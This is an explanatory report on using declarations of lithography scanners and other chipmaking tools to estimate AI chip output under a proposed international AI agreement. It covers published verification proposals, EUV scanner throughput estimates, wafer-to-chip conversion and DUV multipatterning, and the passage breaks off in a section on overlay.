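# Declaring Lithography Scanners and Other Chipmaking Tools as a Measure of AI Chip Output

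## What a declaration of chipmaking tools would be, and why it is proposed

A declaration of chipmaking tools is a state's list, given to other states or to an international inspectorate, of the machines on its territory that can make advanced computer chips. Under an agreement on artificial intelligence, the list would be used to work out how many AI chips the state can produce. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, which is why many proposals for international rules on AI start with chips. No treaty requires any state to declare chipmaking machines for this purpose. The idea has been set out only in parts, across one draft agreement and several research reports on verification, which means checking whether other states are keeping their commitments.

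### From bare wafer to finished accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Each wafer that enters production counts as one wafer start, and chipmakers usually state a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month. The fab makes the logic chip, which does the accelerator's calculations, by forming transistors on the wafer and then adding layers of metal wiring above them.

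Nearly every level takes the same sequence of steps. A deposition tool covers the wafer with a thin film, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive coating, the resist, over the film. The wafer then enters a lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto the resist one field at a time until it has covered the whole wafer. A developing step washes away part of the resist, and an etch tool cuts the remaining pattern into the film underneath. After the wafer is cleaned, and often polished, the next film goes on.

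Each level of the pattern is called a layer, and an advanced logic chip has several dozen. A pass is one exposure of a whole wafer on a scanner. A coarse layer needs one pass, but a very fine one may need several because the fab has to build it up from coarser patterning steps, which is called multipatterning. How often a fab needs multipatterning depends on the scanner. Immersion DUV scanners use deep-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. EUV scanners use extreme-ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print much finer detail in a single pass. A fab that owns EUV scanners still prints many of its layers on the older types.

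Meanwhile, other fabs, usually belonging to other companies, make the memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of thin memory chips with vertical copper connections running through the silicon. The memory wafers go through their own rounds of deposition, lithography and etch. HBM then needs steps that an ordinary memory chip does not, including etching and filling the vertical holes, grinding the wafers thin, and bonding the chips on top of one another. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the logic chip and several HBM stacks side by side on a common base with very dense wiring. Testing takes place at several points in the process.

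A finished accelerator therefore depends on at least three lines of production, and a shortage in any of them holds back the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that covers the same lines. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The treaty's list of activities to monitor runs from HBM and logic fabrication through testing and packaging to assembly. Its definition of chip manufacturing equipment is just as wide. It includes lithography, deposition, etch, metrology (measuring machines), test and advanced packaging, and leaves the complete list to an unwritten annex.

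Estimating how many chips any of these machines can produce requires a few more terms. Rated throughput is the number of wafers per hour that the supplier specifies for a machine under stated test conditions. Effective throughput is the lower number that it handles on a real process. Availability is the share of time in which the machine is fit for production, and utilisation is the share of that available time in which it is processing wafers. Throughput counts a wafer each time it passes through the machine, so if a scanner handles 200 wafers an hour and the process sends every wafer through it 20 times (both numbers are invented), it supports ten wafer starts an hour. All of this goes into the conversion factor, which is the number of wafers or chips per year attributed to one declared tool. The factor matters most for the bottleneck tool, the class of machine whose capacity limits the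 output of the whole line.

### Counting chips and counting machines

A state could declare its output by reporting how many wafers or working accelerators its fabs finished in the last quarter. Inspectors would then check the figure against production logs, shipments and serial numbers. Alternatively, the state could declare the scanners, deposition tools, etch tools and bonding machines at each site, by model and serial number, and the other parties would work out how much a fab with those tools could make.

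Chipmaking machines are much easier to keep track of than chips. An H100 fits in hand luggage and cost about $31,000 in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for sixteen. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of those have no known owner. An EUV scanner is about as big as a bus and needs a purpose-built cleanroom, and only hundreds exist. An inspector can identify one by reading its plate. A complete list of machines would help account for future chip production, but it would not help find chips that already exist.

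The machines also come from very few sellers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV scanners, so inspectors could check a state's declaration against ASML's records. Chip production is also concentrated in a few firms. Three produce HBM, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, so inspectors counting machines would have few places to visit.

Declaring tools would also reveal less confidential information than declaring chip output. To verify a chip count, inspectors would have to look into matters that fabs guard closely, such as how much each customer ordered and the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A list of machines contains neither. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that the need to protect state and commercial secrets was among the pressures that shaped verification in nuclear agreements,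 along with cost and disruption to the sites. A tool list would still carry some risk, since a competitor could learn a good deal about a fab's process from the mix of machines on its floor.

One argument for declaring machines is that they last for many years, so their owner can make chips next year whatever it has promised, whereas a chip count covers only the last quarter. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join the agreement, build up a chip industry under its protection and then withdraw. For that reason, their draft treats the sale of machines more strictly than the sale of chips, which typically last only a few years. The draft also lets its governing council cap the total annual production of AI chips, so that no party accumulates enough excess production capacity for a quick "breakout", a rush to build forbidden AI before others can react. But a production cap does not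 by itself limit capacity, because a fab can meet it by standing half idle while keeping all its machines. Estimating how fast a state could break out therefore requires information about its machines.

A serious objection is that a count of scanners doesn't show what a fab is producing. The same thirty scanners could belong to a fab making accelerators around the clock, one making only phone processors, or one sitting idle. Scher and colleagues concede that some of the processes behind AI chips also produce smartphone chips, but reply that the finished products are easy to tell apart because current AI chips carry large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. This helps only if an inspector can look at the chips as well as the list of scanners.

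Baker points out that a state could report its chipmaking machines accurately but under-report what they produce. Every check he suggests against this measures something other than the number of machines.

A complete list of tools can give an upper limit on chip output. If the conversion factor is generous enough, real output cannot exceed the calculated figure, but it can be anywhere below it. Suppose a country's machines could support three million accelerators a year and its government reports one million. The list cannot show whether the fabs secretly made another half million. This matters least where the permitted number is zero, because inspectors need only establish that production has stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes such a moratorium on new AI chips as one of several possible plans. For checking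 a shutdown, the paper mentions satellite images and electricity monitoring, but not a count of tools.

### What the existing proposals ask for

An appendix to Baker's report comes closest to a real declaration of machines. It imagines an agreement under which states notify an international organisation of cutting-edge AI chips "and of the machines that make them". The notice would cover their existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers, with regular updates. States would report on the machines from certain production and storage sites, through the fabs, to the facilities that destroy old equipment. This would create a record of each machine's whole life, but the same obligation would create one for the chips too. Baker wrote the scheme to show that verified accounts of AI chips could rest mainly on methods used successfully in nuclear arms control, and he says it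 is not a policy suggestion.

Other authors consider inspecting the machines without requiring the state to list them first. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) review ten ways of detecting violations, one of which is inspecting semiconductor plants. They write that inspectors could tell what kind of chip a site can make from the presence of EUV scanners, and might be able to "bound" the number of chips from simple measures such as the floor area or the number of lithography machines. This second point is the closest this literature comes to using a tool count as a stand-in for output, though the authors claim only an upper limit. They list concealing manufacturing capability as the way to defeat such inspections. A bound computed from the visible machines would miss the hidden ones.

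In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors would then check, among other things, that a fab has "the manufacturing capacity claimed". This wording implies that fabs would declare their capacity, though Scher and Thiergart do not specify whether they would count machines or wafers. They also propose that intelligence agencies and an international body track the inputs to chipmaking, from raw materials to EUV machines. They rate fab inspections as highly feasible within a year. They give input tracking a medium rating and a timeline of one to three years, partly because it is unclear whether the raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Tracking only EUV scanners would presumably be easier.

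These ratings deserve little weight. Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and they express low confidence in most of their estimates. A year later, Barnett and colleagues, including Scher, graded the technological readiness of fab surveillance and inspection, and of restrictions on equipment and materials, as medium. They graded verified shutdown of a fab as high. The two papers define their scales differently, so the difference in grades does not clearly show a change of view.

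The draft treaty proposes the most extensive controls. Article VI would have a technical body monitor chip plants and key inputs, and would halt AI chip production wherever tracking is not feasible. No party could sell or transfer AI chip manufacturing equipment without that body's authorisation. Transfers of chips between parties would have a presumption of approval, but each transfer of a machine, even within a single member state, would need consensus in an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China. Sales to outsiders would face a presumption of denial. To enforce these rules, the technical body would have to know where many machines are. However, the register that Scher and colleagues spell out in Article V is for chips. It would record their location, type, quantity and serial numbers, and be updated at least every 90 days.

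The article is also hard to apply because it lets equipment for advanced non-AI chips move freely among the parties but requires the council's consent for equipment for AI chips, and the same scanner can make both. The draft leaves the precise definitions to its annexes. Until those are written, the consent requirement could cover nearly every advanced scanner in the world or relatively few.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, give a different reason for tracking chipmaking equipment. They ask when each kind of control would stop working as the amount of computing needed for dangerous AI falls. They think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because such a plant is too large and complex. If simpler chips became sufficient, secret fabs would become possible, and tracking the equipment as well as the chips would strengthen the controls. They do not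 consider this pressing, because hidden data centres would become hard to find well before hidden fabs did.

Their comparison of eight proposals, including three of those above, also shows that machines play a small part in this field. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, three include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment. The comparison has no category for a register of machines. Scher or Barnett, or both, contributed to four of the six works discussed here, so agreement among those four is not independent support.

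None of these proposals would let a state declare its chipmaking tools instead of its chips. Those that cover tools also count or track chips, and they treat the tools as additional evidence or as equipment to which access should be restricted. Replacing chip declarations entirely would require a defensible estimate of how many chips one machine represents per year. Wasil and colleagues, who come closest to the idea, do not give one.

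## From scanner count to wafers and AI chips

Converting scanners into AI chips takes two calculations. The first gives the number of wafers that a fab's scanners can process in a year:

> wafers per year = scanners × effective throughput × availability × utilisation × 8,760 ÷ passes per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours. Multiplying these by availability and utilisation gives the hours a scanner spends processing wafers, and multiplying those hours by effective throughput gives its passes per year. Dividing that by the number of passes each wafer needs gives wafers per year.

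The second calculation goes from wafers to chips:

> AI chips per year = wafers per year × dies per wafer × yield × AI share

A die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip, and the AI share is the fraction of the fab's wafers that carry AI chips.

The first formula covers one type of scanner at a time. For EUV scanners, it gives the number of wafers those machines could support. A fab short of etch tools or immersion scanners will make fewer.

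### A gigawatt of AI chips

Dylan Patel, who runs the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, did this calculation in the podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), so his numbers are round. He did it for one gigawatt of Rubin chips, the generation of accelerators that Nvidia planned to release in late 2026. That many chips would fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt of electrical power, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces.

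Patel estimates that the chips need about 55,000 wafers from a 3 nm process, 6,000 from an older 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of memory chip that makers stack into HBM. (Names such as "3 nm" are labels for generations of technology and no longer describe a measurement on the chip.) Each 3 nm wafer needs 20 EUV passes, so those wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million without itemising the rest, but ASML's figures reproduce it. Amit Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, a presentation to ASML's investors, gives an average of five passes per DRAM wafer. That adds 850,000 passes, and the 5 nm wafers, at about ten passes each, add about 60,000.

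Patel assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers per hour and is up 90% of the time. This gives 75 × 0.9 × 8,760, or about 591,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips each year takes 3.4 scanners. Patel rounds this to three and a half. About 2.0 of the 3.4 would be in logic fabs and 1.4 in memory fabs, which may be in another country.

The result depends heavily on the assumed speed of 75 wafers per hour. Tom's Hardware, in *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, lists ASML's current standard EUV scanner, the NXE:3800E, at 195 wafers per hour, upgradable to 230. At 230 and the same 90% uptime, one scanner makes 1.81 million passes a year, and a gigawatt needs only 1.1 scanners. A scanner hidden from a declaration could therefore supply about 0.9 gigawatts of AI chips a year, compared with 0.3 at Patel's speed. Patel expects about 700 EUV scanners worldwide by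 the end of the decade. He estimates that they could supply 200 gigawatts a year if all of them were used for AI chips, but at 230 wafers per hour they could supply more than 600.

An earlier estimate falls between the two. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) assumed 160 wafers per hour, 84% uptime and 20 passes. That gives about 59,000 wafers a year per scanner, twice the 29,600 that follow from Patel's inputs. The whole gap comes from throughput, since the pass counts are equal and Patel's uptime is slightly higher. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own cross-check supports a figure close to Patel's. They write that half of the roughly 150 scanners then in the world could make about 2 million wafers a year, and that this agrees with a separate estimate of leading-edge production. That is about 27,000 wafers per scanner, whereas 75 scanners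 at 59,000 each would make 4.4 million.

### Why scanners run below their rated speed

ASML rates its scanners under fixed conditions. For the NXE:3400B, an older model, it specified 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest field size the machine can print, at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the light energy that reaches the resist. Because the light source has limited power, a higher dose forces the scanner to sweep more slowly across each field.

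ASML's specification for the next model, the NXE:3400C, shows how much a higher dose slows the scanner. It gives at least 170 wafers per hour at 20 millijoules and 135 at 30. A wafer therefore takes 21.2 seconds at the lower dose and 26.7 at the higher one, so ten extra millijoules add 5.5 seconds. If the time per wafer keeps rising linearly with dose, which is only a rough assumption, the machine would process 83 wafers per hour at 60 millijoules and would slow to Patel's figure of 75 at about 69.

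Fabs have good reason to use high doses. When few photons reach a tiny feature, random variation in their number can leave the feature misshapen or missing, and more light makes this less likely. Fred Chen (2023), in *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, suggests production doses could exceed 100 millijoules. He offers this as one possible explanation for low output and has no measurements to support it.

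Newer machines have brighter sources, so a given dose slows them less. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a presentation by ASML staff, rates the NXE:3600D at 160 wafers per hour and the NXE:3800E at 220 or more, both at a dose of 30 millijoules. The dose would have to reach at least 88 millijoules to slow a machine from 220 wafers per hour to 75 by itself, and more if part of the cycle is fixed overhead. A rating also means little without its dose. Tom's Hardware gives 175 wafers per hour, but at a higher dose of 50 millijoules, for the EXE:5200B, one of ASML's new high-NA scanners, whose wider optics print finer detail.

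Other test conditions favour speed too. CDRinfo's *SPIE* (2018) reports a demonstration in which ASML reached 140 wafers per hour without a pellicle, the thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask (the plate carrying the circuit pattern). ASML's current pellicle transmits over 90% of the light, according to Tom's Hardware. An EUV mask is a mirror, so the light crosses the pellicle twice and can lose almost a fifth of its energy. ASML's test conditions also specify a clean collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source. Tin from the source gradually dirties the collector, and Chen's *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, which summarises an ASML talk, gives the decline as 10% after about 46 days of operation.

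Making real products also slows the scanner. If a chip's dimensions do not fill the field, the wafer may need more than 96 fields, and the scanner has to stop and reposition for each. Wafers arrive in lots, usually of up to 25, and a new lot may need a different mask and fresh alignment. A fab with many products loses more time to these changes than one that runs a single chip for months.

None of this gives a precise speed, so ASML's records of machines in the field are a better test of Patel's number. Maas and colleagues reported that customers had exposed 59 million wafers on EUV scanners by the end of 2021 and 111 million a year later. Over that year, the total number of scanners shipped rose from 127 to 181. Dividing the year's 52 million exposures by the average of 154 machines gives about 340,000 per scanner, or 39 for every hour of the year. These must be passes, with each wafer counted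 every time it goes through a scanner, because 52 million is almost twice the number of advanced logic and DRAM wafers that ASML expected the entire industry to start in 2025.

The average is low partly because scanners do not go into use as soon as they ship. Patel says reassembling and testing one at the customer's site takes many months. But even if the 127 machines shipped before 2022 had made all of the year's passes, they would have averaged only 409,000 each.

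Chen reached a similar result, 904 wafers per day per machine in late 2022, and gave two possible explanations. The scanners either ran at 120 wafers per hour or more and were idle over 60% of the time, or were rarely idle and ran at fewer than 40 wafers per hour. Research wafers probably took up some of the time in either case. The parties to an AI agreement would need to know which explanation is right, because an idle scanner can start production almost immediately, while one that runs slowly to avoid defects cannot easily speed up.

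Some scanners exposed many more wafers than the average. Fifty-one scanners each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022, up from 15 scanners in 2021. One scanner averaged over 2,900 wafers a day for a week, or 121 per hour including any downtime.

ASML has also planned for scanners to produce far less than their rated output. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) cites a rule that ASML published in 2018, under which one scanner could print one layer for about 45,000 wafer starts per month. That is 540,000 passes a year, about half of what the NXE:3400B would make if it ran nonstop at its rated 125 wafers per hour. Another Live in the Future article assumes 200 wafers per hour for 7,000 hours a year, or 1.4 million passes. The table applies each estimate to Patel's gigawatt.

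| Basis | Passes per scanner per year | Wafers per year at 20 passes | Scanners per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all machines in 2022, from Maas and colleagues | 340,000 | 17,000 | 5.9 |
| ASML's planning rule of 2018 | 540,000 | 27,000 | 3.7 |
| Patel | 591,000 | 29,600 | 3.4 |
| Best week of 2022, kept up for a year | 1,060,000 | 53,000 | 1.9 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | 1,177,000 | 59,000 | 1.7 |
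| Live in the Future | 1,400,000 | 70,000 | 1.4 |
| 230 wafers per hour, 90% availability | 1,813,000 | 91,000 | 1.1 |

Patel's 75 is a reasonable guess for the average output of a mix of old and new machines. He does not explain it, but he has no separate term for utilisation, so the number probably includes some idle time. It is much too low for an upper limit on production, since at least one scanner in 2022 ran for a week at nearly 1.8 times his annual rate. Inspectors who wanted a safe upper limit would have to use a figure close to the one in the last row, which is more than five times the 2022 average.

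### How many EUV passes a wafer needs

The number of passes depends on the process. The trade site SemiWiki, reporting on an ASML update in 2022, gave figures of ten or more EUV layers for 5 nm logic, about 20 for 3 nm and about five for DRAM. Harchandani put the average for advanced logic at 19 to 21 EUV layers in 2025 and expected it to reach 25 to 30 by 2030. He expected DRAM to rise from five EUV layers to between seven and ten. Patel counts around 70 layers on a 3 nm wafer, and immersion and older scanners print the ones that don't use EUV.

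The number of EUV layers can vary within a process generation. Live in the Future gives about 25 for N3B, TSMC's first 3 nm process, and about 19 for N3E, a cheaper version that replaced some double exposures with single ones. The same scanners could therefore handle almost a third more N3E wafers than N3B wafers. For the 2 nm process, Live in the Future forecasts 20 to 22 layers.

A conversion factor would also go out of date. If a gigawatt of chips needed the same wafers in 2030 as in Patel's example, Harchandani's forecasts would raise the 2 million passes to 2.6–3.4 million. He counts each high-NA exposure as two ordinary ones in his averages, so a fab with both types of scanner would make fewer physical passes than those averages.

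His forecasts also allow a rough check on scanner speed. For 2025 he expected the industry to start 0.7 million logic wafers a month at 7 nm and below, and 1.7 million DRAM wafers. At 20 EUV passes per logic wafer and five per DRAM wafer, they would need 270 million passes a year. Patel estimates that 250 to 300 EUV scanners are installed, so each would have to make 0.9 to 1.1 million passes a year. The real requirement is probably lower, because some 7 nm wafers and older types of DRAM need few EUV passes or none. Still, the comparison suggests that 75 wafers per hour is more likely too low for today's machines than too high.

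### How the errors multiply

Throughput is by far the least certain term in the first formula. The rated figure of 230 is 3.1 times Patel's 75.

Availability varies much less. Chen's summary of the 2021 talk gives a range of 75% to 95%, a factor of about 1.3. ASML's average was around 75% in 2019, and 85% for customers who put off updates, according to AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime*. By 2022 the average was a little under 90%, according to SemiWiki. New types of machine start lower. *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026) gives 84% for the high-NA scanners in July 2026.

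*Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the long-run utilisation rate of fabs at around 80%. At full utilisation, the same scanners would produce 1.25 times as many wafers. The range of 19 to 25 passes for a 3 nm wafer adds another factor of about 1.3 to the spread in estimated wafer output.

A scanner supports about 16,000 wafers a year if every input is set to its least productive value, and about 101,000, or 6.4 times as many, if every input is set to its most productive. A state that wanted to look harmless could defend the lower figure and a suspicious rival the higher one, each citing a plausible source for every input.

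The four terms are unlikely to all be off in the same direction. If they vary independently, the usual method is to add the squares of the factors' logarithms and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined factor. That factor is about 3.3, barely more than the factor for throughput alone, which accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the variance. The terms are not quite independent, since a fab can sometimes print a difficult layer either in one slow pass at a high dose or in two faster ones. But learning a fab's exact pass count, which it would want to keep secret, would hardly improve the estimate. A log of each scanner's exposures would help far more, because it would replace the estimates of throughput, availability and utilisation with one measured number.

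Without such logs, the factor would need regular revision. On a 2025 earnings call, ASML's management said it expected advanced customers to add about 30% more EUV capacity than in 2024 with about the same number of new machines (*Earnings Call Transcript*). A count of scanners would not show that increase.

### From wafers to AI chips

The second formula starts with the size of the die. Live in the Future estimates that a wafer holds about 65 dies the size of the H100's, which measures 814 square millimetres. At an assumed yield of 60%, 39 of them work. A scanner that printed only these wafers would support about 1.2 million chips a year at Patel's speed and 3.5 million at the rated speed.

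Yield depends partly on which chips the manufacturer accepts, because Nvidia can switch off faulty sections of a large chip and sell the rest. An 80% yield would raise the number of good dies per wafer to 52. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators each join two large dies, so the same wafers produce roughly half as many accelerators as they would with one die each. Patel's wafer figures for a gigawatt already account for yield and dies per accelerator, but anyone checking the 55,000 figure would need to know the yield and the chip design.

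The AI share can change without any change to the scanners, because a fab can switch from phone processors to accelerators on the same process by changing only the masks. Patel says such capacity has moved from phones and PCs to data-centre chips in recent years, and that Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

Nvidia's share of leading-edge wafers has grown much faster than the number of EUV scanners. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated in 2023 that Nvidia took about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and thought this was probably right to within a factor of ten. Live in the Future puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's most advanced wafers at 30% to 40% in 2026. Both estimates are rough, and the second covers only TSMC. But even if the first was ten times too low, the share has grown at least sixfold, while the number of scanners has roughly doubled.

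An upper limit has to assume that every wafer goes to AI, because the scanner count can't rule this out. On these estimates, that assumption alone would have overstated Nvidia's output by a factor of about 200 in 2023, and would overstate it by a factor of about three today. The limit has become more informative as AI's share of the industry has grown.

Harchandani forecast 2025 chip sales of $156 billion for servers, data centres and storage, $149 billion for smartphones and $92 billion for PCs. These figures don't show AI chips' share of wafers either, because a wafer of AI chips sells for far more than a wafer of phone processors.

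Memory has the same problem, because DRAM makers use EUV scanners for ordinary memory as well as for the chips in HBM. Harchandani estimated that AI servers could need about 1 million DRAM wafer starts a month by 2030, out of 2.5 million for all uses. That million includes wafers for the ordinary memory modules that AI servers use alongside HBM, so even a perfect count of HBM would miss part of the memory going to AI.

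Even a small change in AI's share of wafers matters. Patel's gigawatt needs about 4,600 3 nm wafers and 14,000 DRAM wafers a month, less than 1% of the advanced logic and DRAM wafers that Harchandani expected the industry to start in 2025. If chipmakers moved one percentage point of that capacity from phones and PCs to AI, they could supply the wafers for more than another gigawatt every year without adding a scanner. Inspectors would need production records or customers' orders to notice the shift, and chipmakers were supposed to be able to keep those private under a tool declaration.

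## Immersion scanners and repeated exposure

A fab without EUV scanners can still make AI chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, makes Ascend AI chips for the Chinese electronics company Huawei. The Dutch government has barred ASML from shipping EUV scanners to China since 2019, so SMIC prints its finest layers on immersion DUV scanners, running each wafer through them more times than EUV would require. An estimate based on a declaration of EUV scanners alone would therefore put SMIC's AI chip output at zero.

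### Why one exposure is not enough

Light spreads out as it passes through the pattern on a mask, and it spreads at wider angles when the lines are closer together. The lens has to catch this light to reproduce the lines. If the angle is too wide, the resist receives an even blur. A simple formula gives the finest pitch, meaning the distance from one line to the next, that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

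> finest pitch = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide an angle of light the lens can handle. Water between the lens and the wafer raises it to 1.35, whereas a lens working in air cannot exceed 1. At a wavelength of 193 nm, the finest possible pitch is about 71 nm, and fabs print slightly above that limit. The same formula gives about 20 nm for a standard EUV scanner.

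SMIC's newest process has wiring pitches both above and below the limit for a single immersion exposure. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a SemiAnalysis teardown of a Huawei phone processor, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) measured pitches of 80 to 82 nm in several upper wiring layers, which one exposure can print. The lowest wiring layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the limit.

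### How fabs print finer lines

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch, which splits one pattern between two masks. Suppose a layer needs lines at a pitch of 40 nm and the scanner can print no finer than 80 nm. One mask carries the odd-numbered lines and the other carries the even-numbered ones. The fab deposits a hard mask, a tough film that holds the pattern, and coats it with resist. The scanner exposes the odd lines, and an etch tool cuts them into the hard mask. The fab then strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, exposes the even lines in the gaps and etches those too. A third etch transfers the combined pattern into the film below. Splitting the pattern between three or four masks gives even finer lines, but each added mask requires another pass through the scanner and another etch.

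Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) makes the same lines from one exposure. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 80 nm and etches them into a temporary layer, leaving a row of ridges called mandrels. It then coats everything with a thin, even film. An etch that works straight down removes this film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the ridges, where it forms walls called spacers. Another etch removes the mandrels, leaving two spacers for each one. This halves the pitch to 40 nm, and a final etch transfers the pattern into the layer below.

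Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) repeats the process, using the first set of spacers to shape a second set of mandrels. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC uses SAQP to make its transistors' fins, the thin upright strips that carry the current. One exposure prints lines at a pitch of 128 nm, which the first round of spacers halves to 64 nm and the second to 32 nm.

Spacers form closed loops around the mandrels. The fab usually has to cut these loops to make separate wires, and each cut takes its own mask, pass and etch. The table counts the steps in the simplest version of each method. Real processes add protective films and cleaning steps.

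| Method | Finest pitch, starting from 80 nm | Scanner passes | Masks | Extra film depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Litho-etch, two masks | 40 nm | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Litho-etch, three masks | 27 nm | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Litho-etch, four masks | 20 nm | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| SADP | 40 nm | 1, plus 1 per cut | 1, plus 1 per cut | 2 | 4, plus 1 per cut |
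| SAQP | 20 nm | 1, plus 1 per cut | 1, plus 1 per cut | 4 | 7, plus 1 per cut |

Quadruple patterning by litho-etch takes four exposures, one for each mask. In SAQP, "quadruple" refers to the density of the lines, and a single exposure defines all of them. Further exposures cut the lines, so the total depends on the number of cuts. *The right moves to 10 nanometer and beyond*, a 2014 presentation by Martin van den Brink, then ASML's chief technology officer, shows the same lithography steps for SADP and SAQP: one exposure for the mandrels, one to cut the spacers and at least one more to cut the finished pattern. In that scheme, moving from double to quadruple patterning adds work for deposition and etch tools but need not add any scanner passes.

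The total can also be far above four. Spacers make only straight parallel lines, so a layer with wires running in two directions may have to be split into two or three. Van den Brink estimated that immersion scanners would need six to eight exposures over three layers to replace one two-directional EUV layer at 10 nm, at more than 2.5 times the cost. He also showed chips with one-directional wiring taking up 15% more area, so about 13% fewer fit on each wafer. He predicted as many as 13 immersion passes for some layers at 7 nm, according to eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML*. ASML was trying to persuade chipmakers to adopt EUV at the time, so he had a reason to pick the worst cases.

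### Immersion passes per wafer

Van den Brink's presentation also gives the total number of lithography steps per wafer as six at 28 nm, eight at 20 nm, 23 at 10 nm and 34 at 7 nm without EUV. With EUV on every fine layer, the 7 nm process would need only nine. These 2014 projections seem to cover only the critical layers, since even a 28 nm chip needs dozens of masks in all.

The total number of masks in a process is an upper limit on the number used in immersion scanners, because fabs print coarse layers on older, cheaper machines. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates, from the height of the bars in a TSMC graph, about 60 masks at 16 nm, 78 at 10 nm and 87 at 7 nm. TSMC's 5 nm process has about 81 because EUV replaced many immersion masks. Without EUV, it would have needed about 115.

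Van den Brink gives no figure for 5 nm without EUV, but combining his counts with TSMC's allows an estimate. From 10 nm to 7 nm, his count rises by 11 and TSMC's total by nine, so nearly all the added masks appear to be for critical immersion layers. If that also holds for the 28 masks added between 7 nm and an all-immersion 5 nm process, the critical passes rise from 34 to about 62. The chip design software company Cadence read the same graph as showing about 75 masks for 5 nm with EUV and over 100 without. Using Cadence's reading, the estimate would be 60.

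The number of passes a scanner makes in a year is better documented for immersion scanners than for EUV scanners. SPIE's *Lithography continues to drive Moore's law* reports that one NXT:1950i, an ASML immersion scanner first shipped in 2009, processed a record 1.5 million wafers in a year. The next table assumes every scanner matches that record. In each range of passes, the low end counts only critical layers, and the high end treats every mask as an immersion mask. The last column is for 90 scanners, roughly the number Chinese firms bought in 2024.

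| Process without EUV | Immersion passes per wafer | Wafers per scanner per year | Wafers per month from 90 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 6 to 60 | 25,000 to 250,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |
| 7 nm | 34 to 87 | 17,000 to 44,000 | 130,000 to 330,000 |
| 5 nm | 62 to 115 | 13,000 to 24,000 | 98,000 to 180,000 |

Based on critical-layer counts, a fleet that switched from 28 nm to 7 nm would lose 82% of its wafer output, and one that switched to 5 nm would lose 90%. Based on counts of all masks, the losses would be about 31% and 48%. The actual loss at each node is between the two estimates and depends on how many of the coarser layers a fab sends to its immersion scanners.

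ASML has partly offset the extra passes by making the machines faster. De Graaf, Weichselbaum and colleagues (2016) write in *NXT:1980Di immersion scanner for 7nm and 5nm production nodes* that ASML raised throughput from 250 to 275 wafers per hour because of the growing use of multipatterning. That 10% gain is small compared with a rise in critical passes from six to 34.

### Overlay, rework and yield

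Every additional pass has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer. Engineers call any misalignment "overlay". In litho-etch-litho-etch, a second exposure that lands 4 nm to one side turns a row of equal 20 nm gaps into alternating gaps of 16 and 24 nm. SADP avoids this problem for the lines, because the thickness of a film sets their spacing, but the cuts still have to be aligned. In the lowest wiring layer of SMIC's process, Ahmad and Wagner measured wires 21.5 to 24 nm wide at the 32.5 nm pitch, which leaves gaps of about 10 nm.

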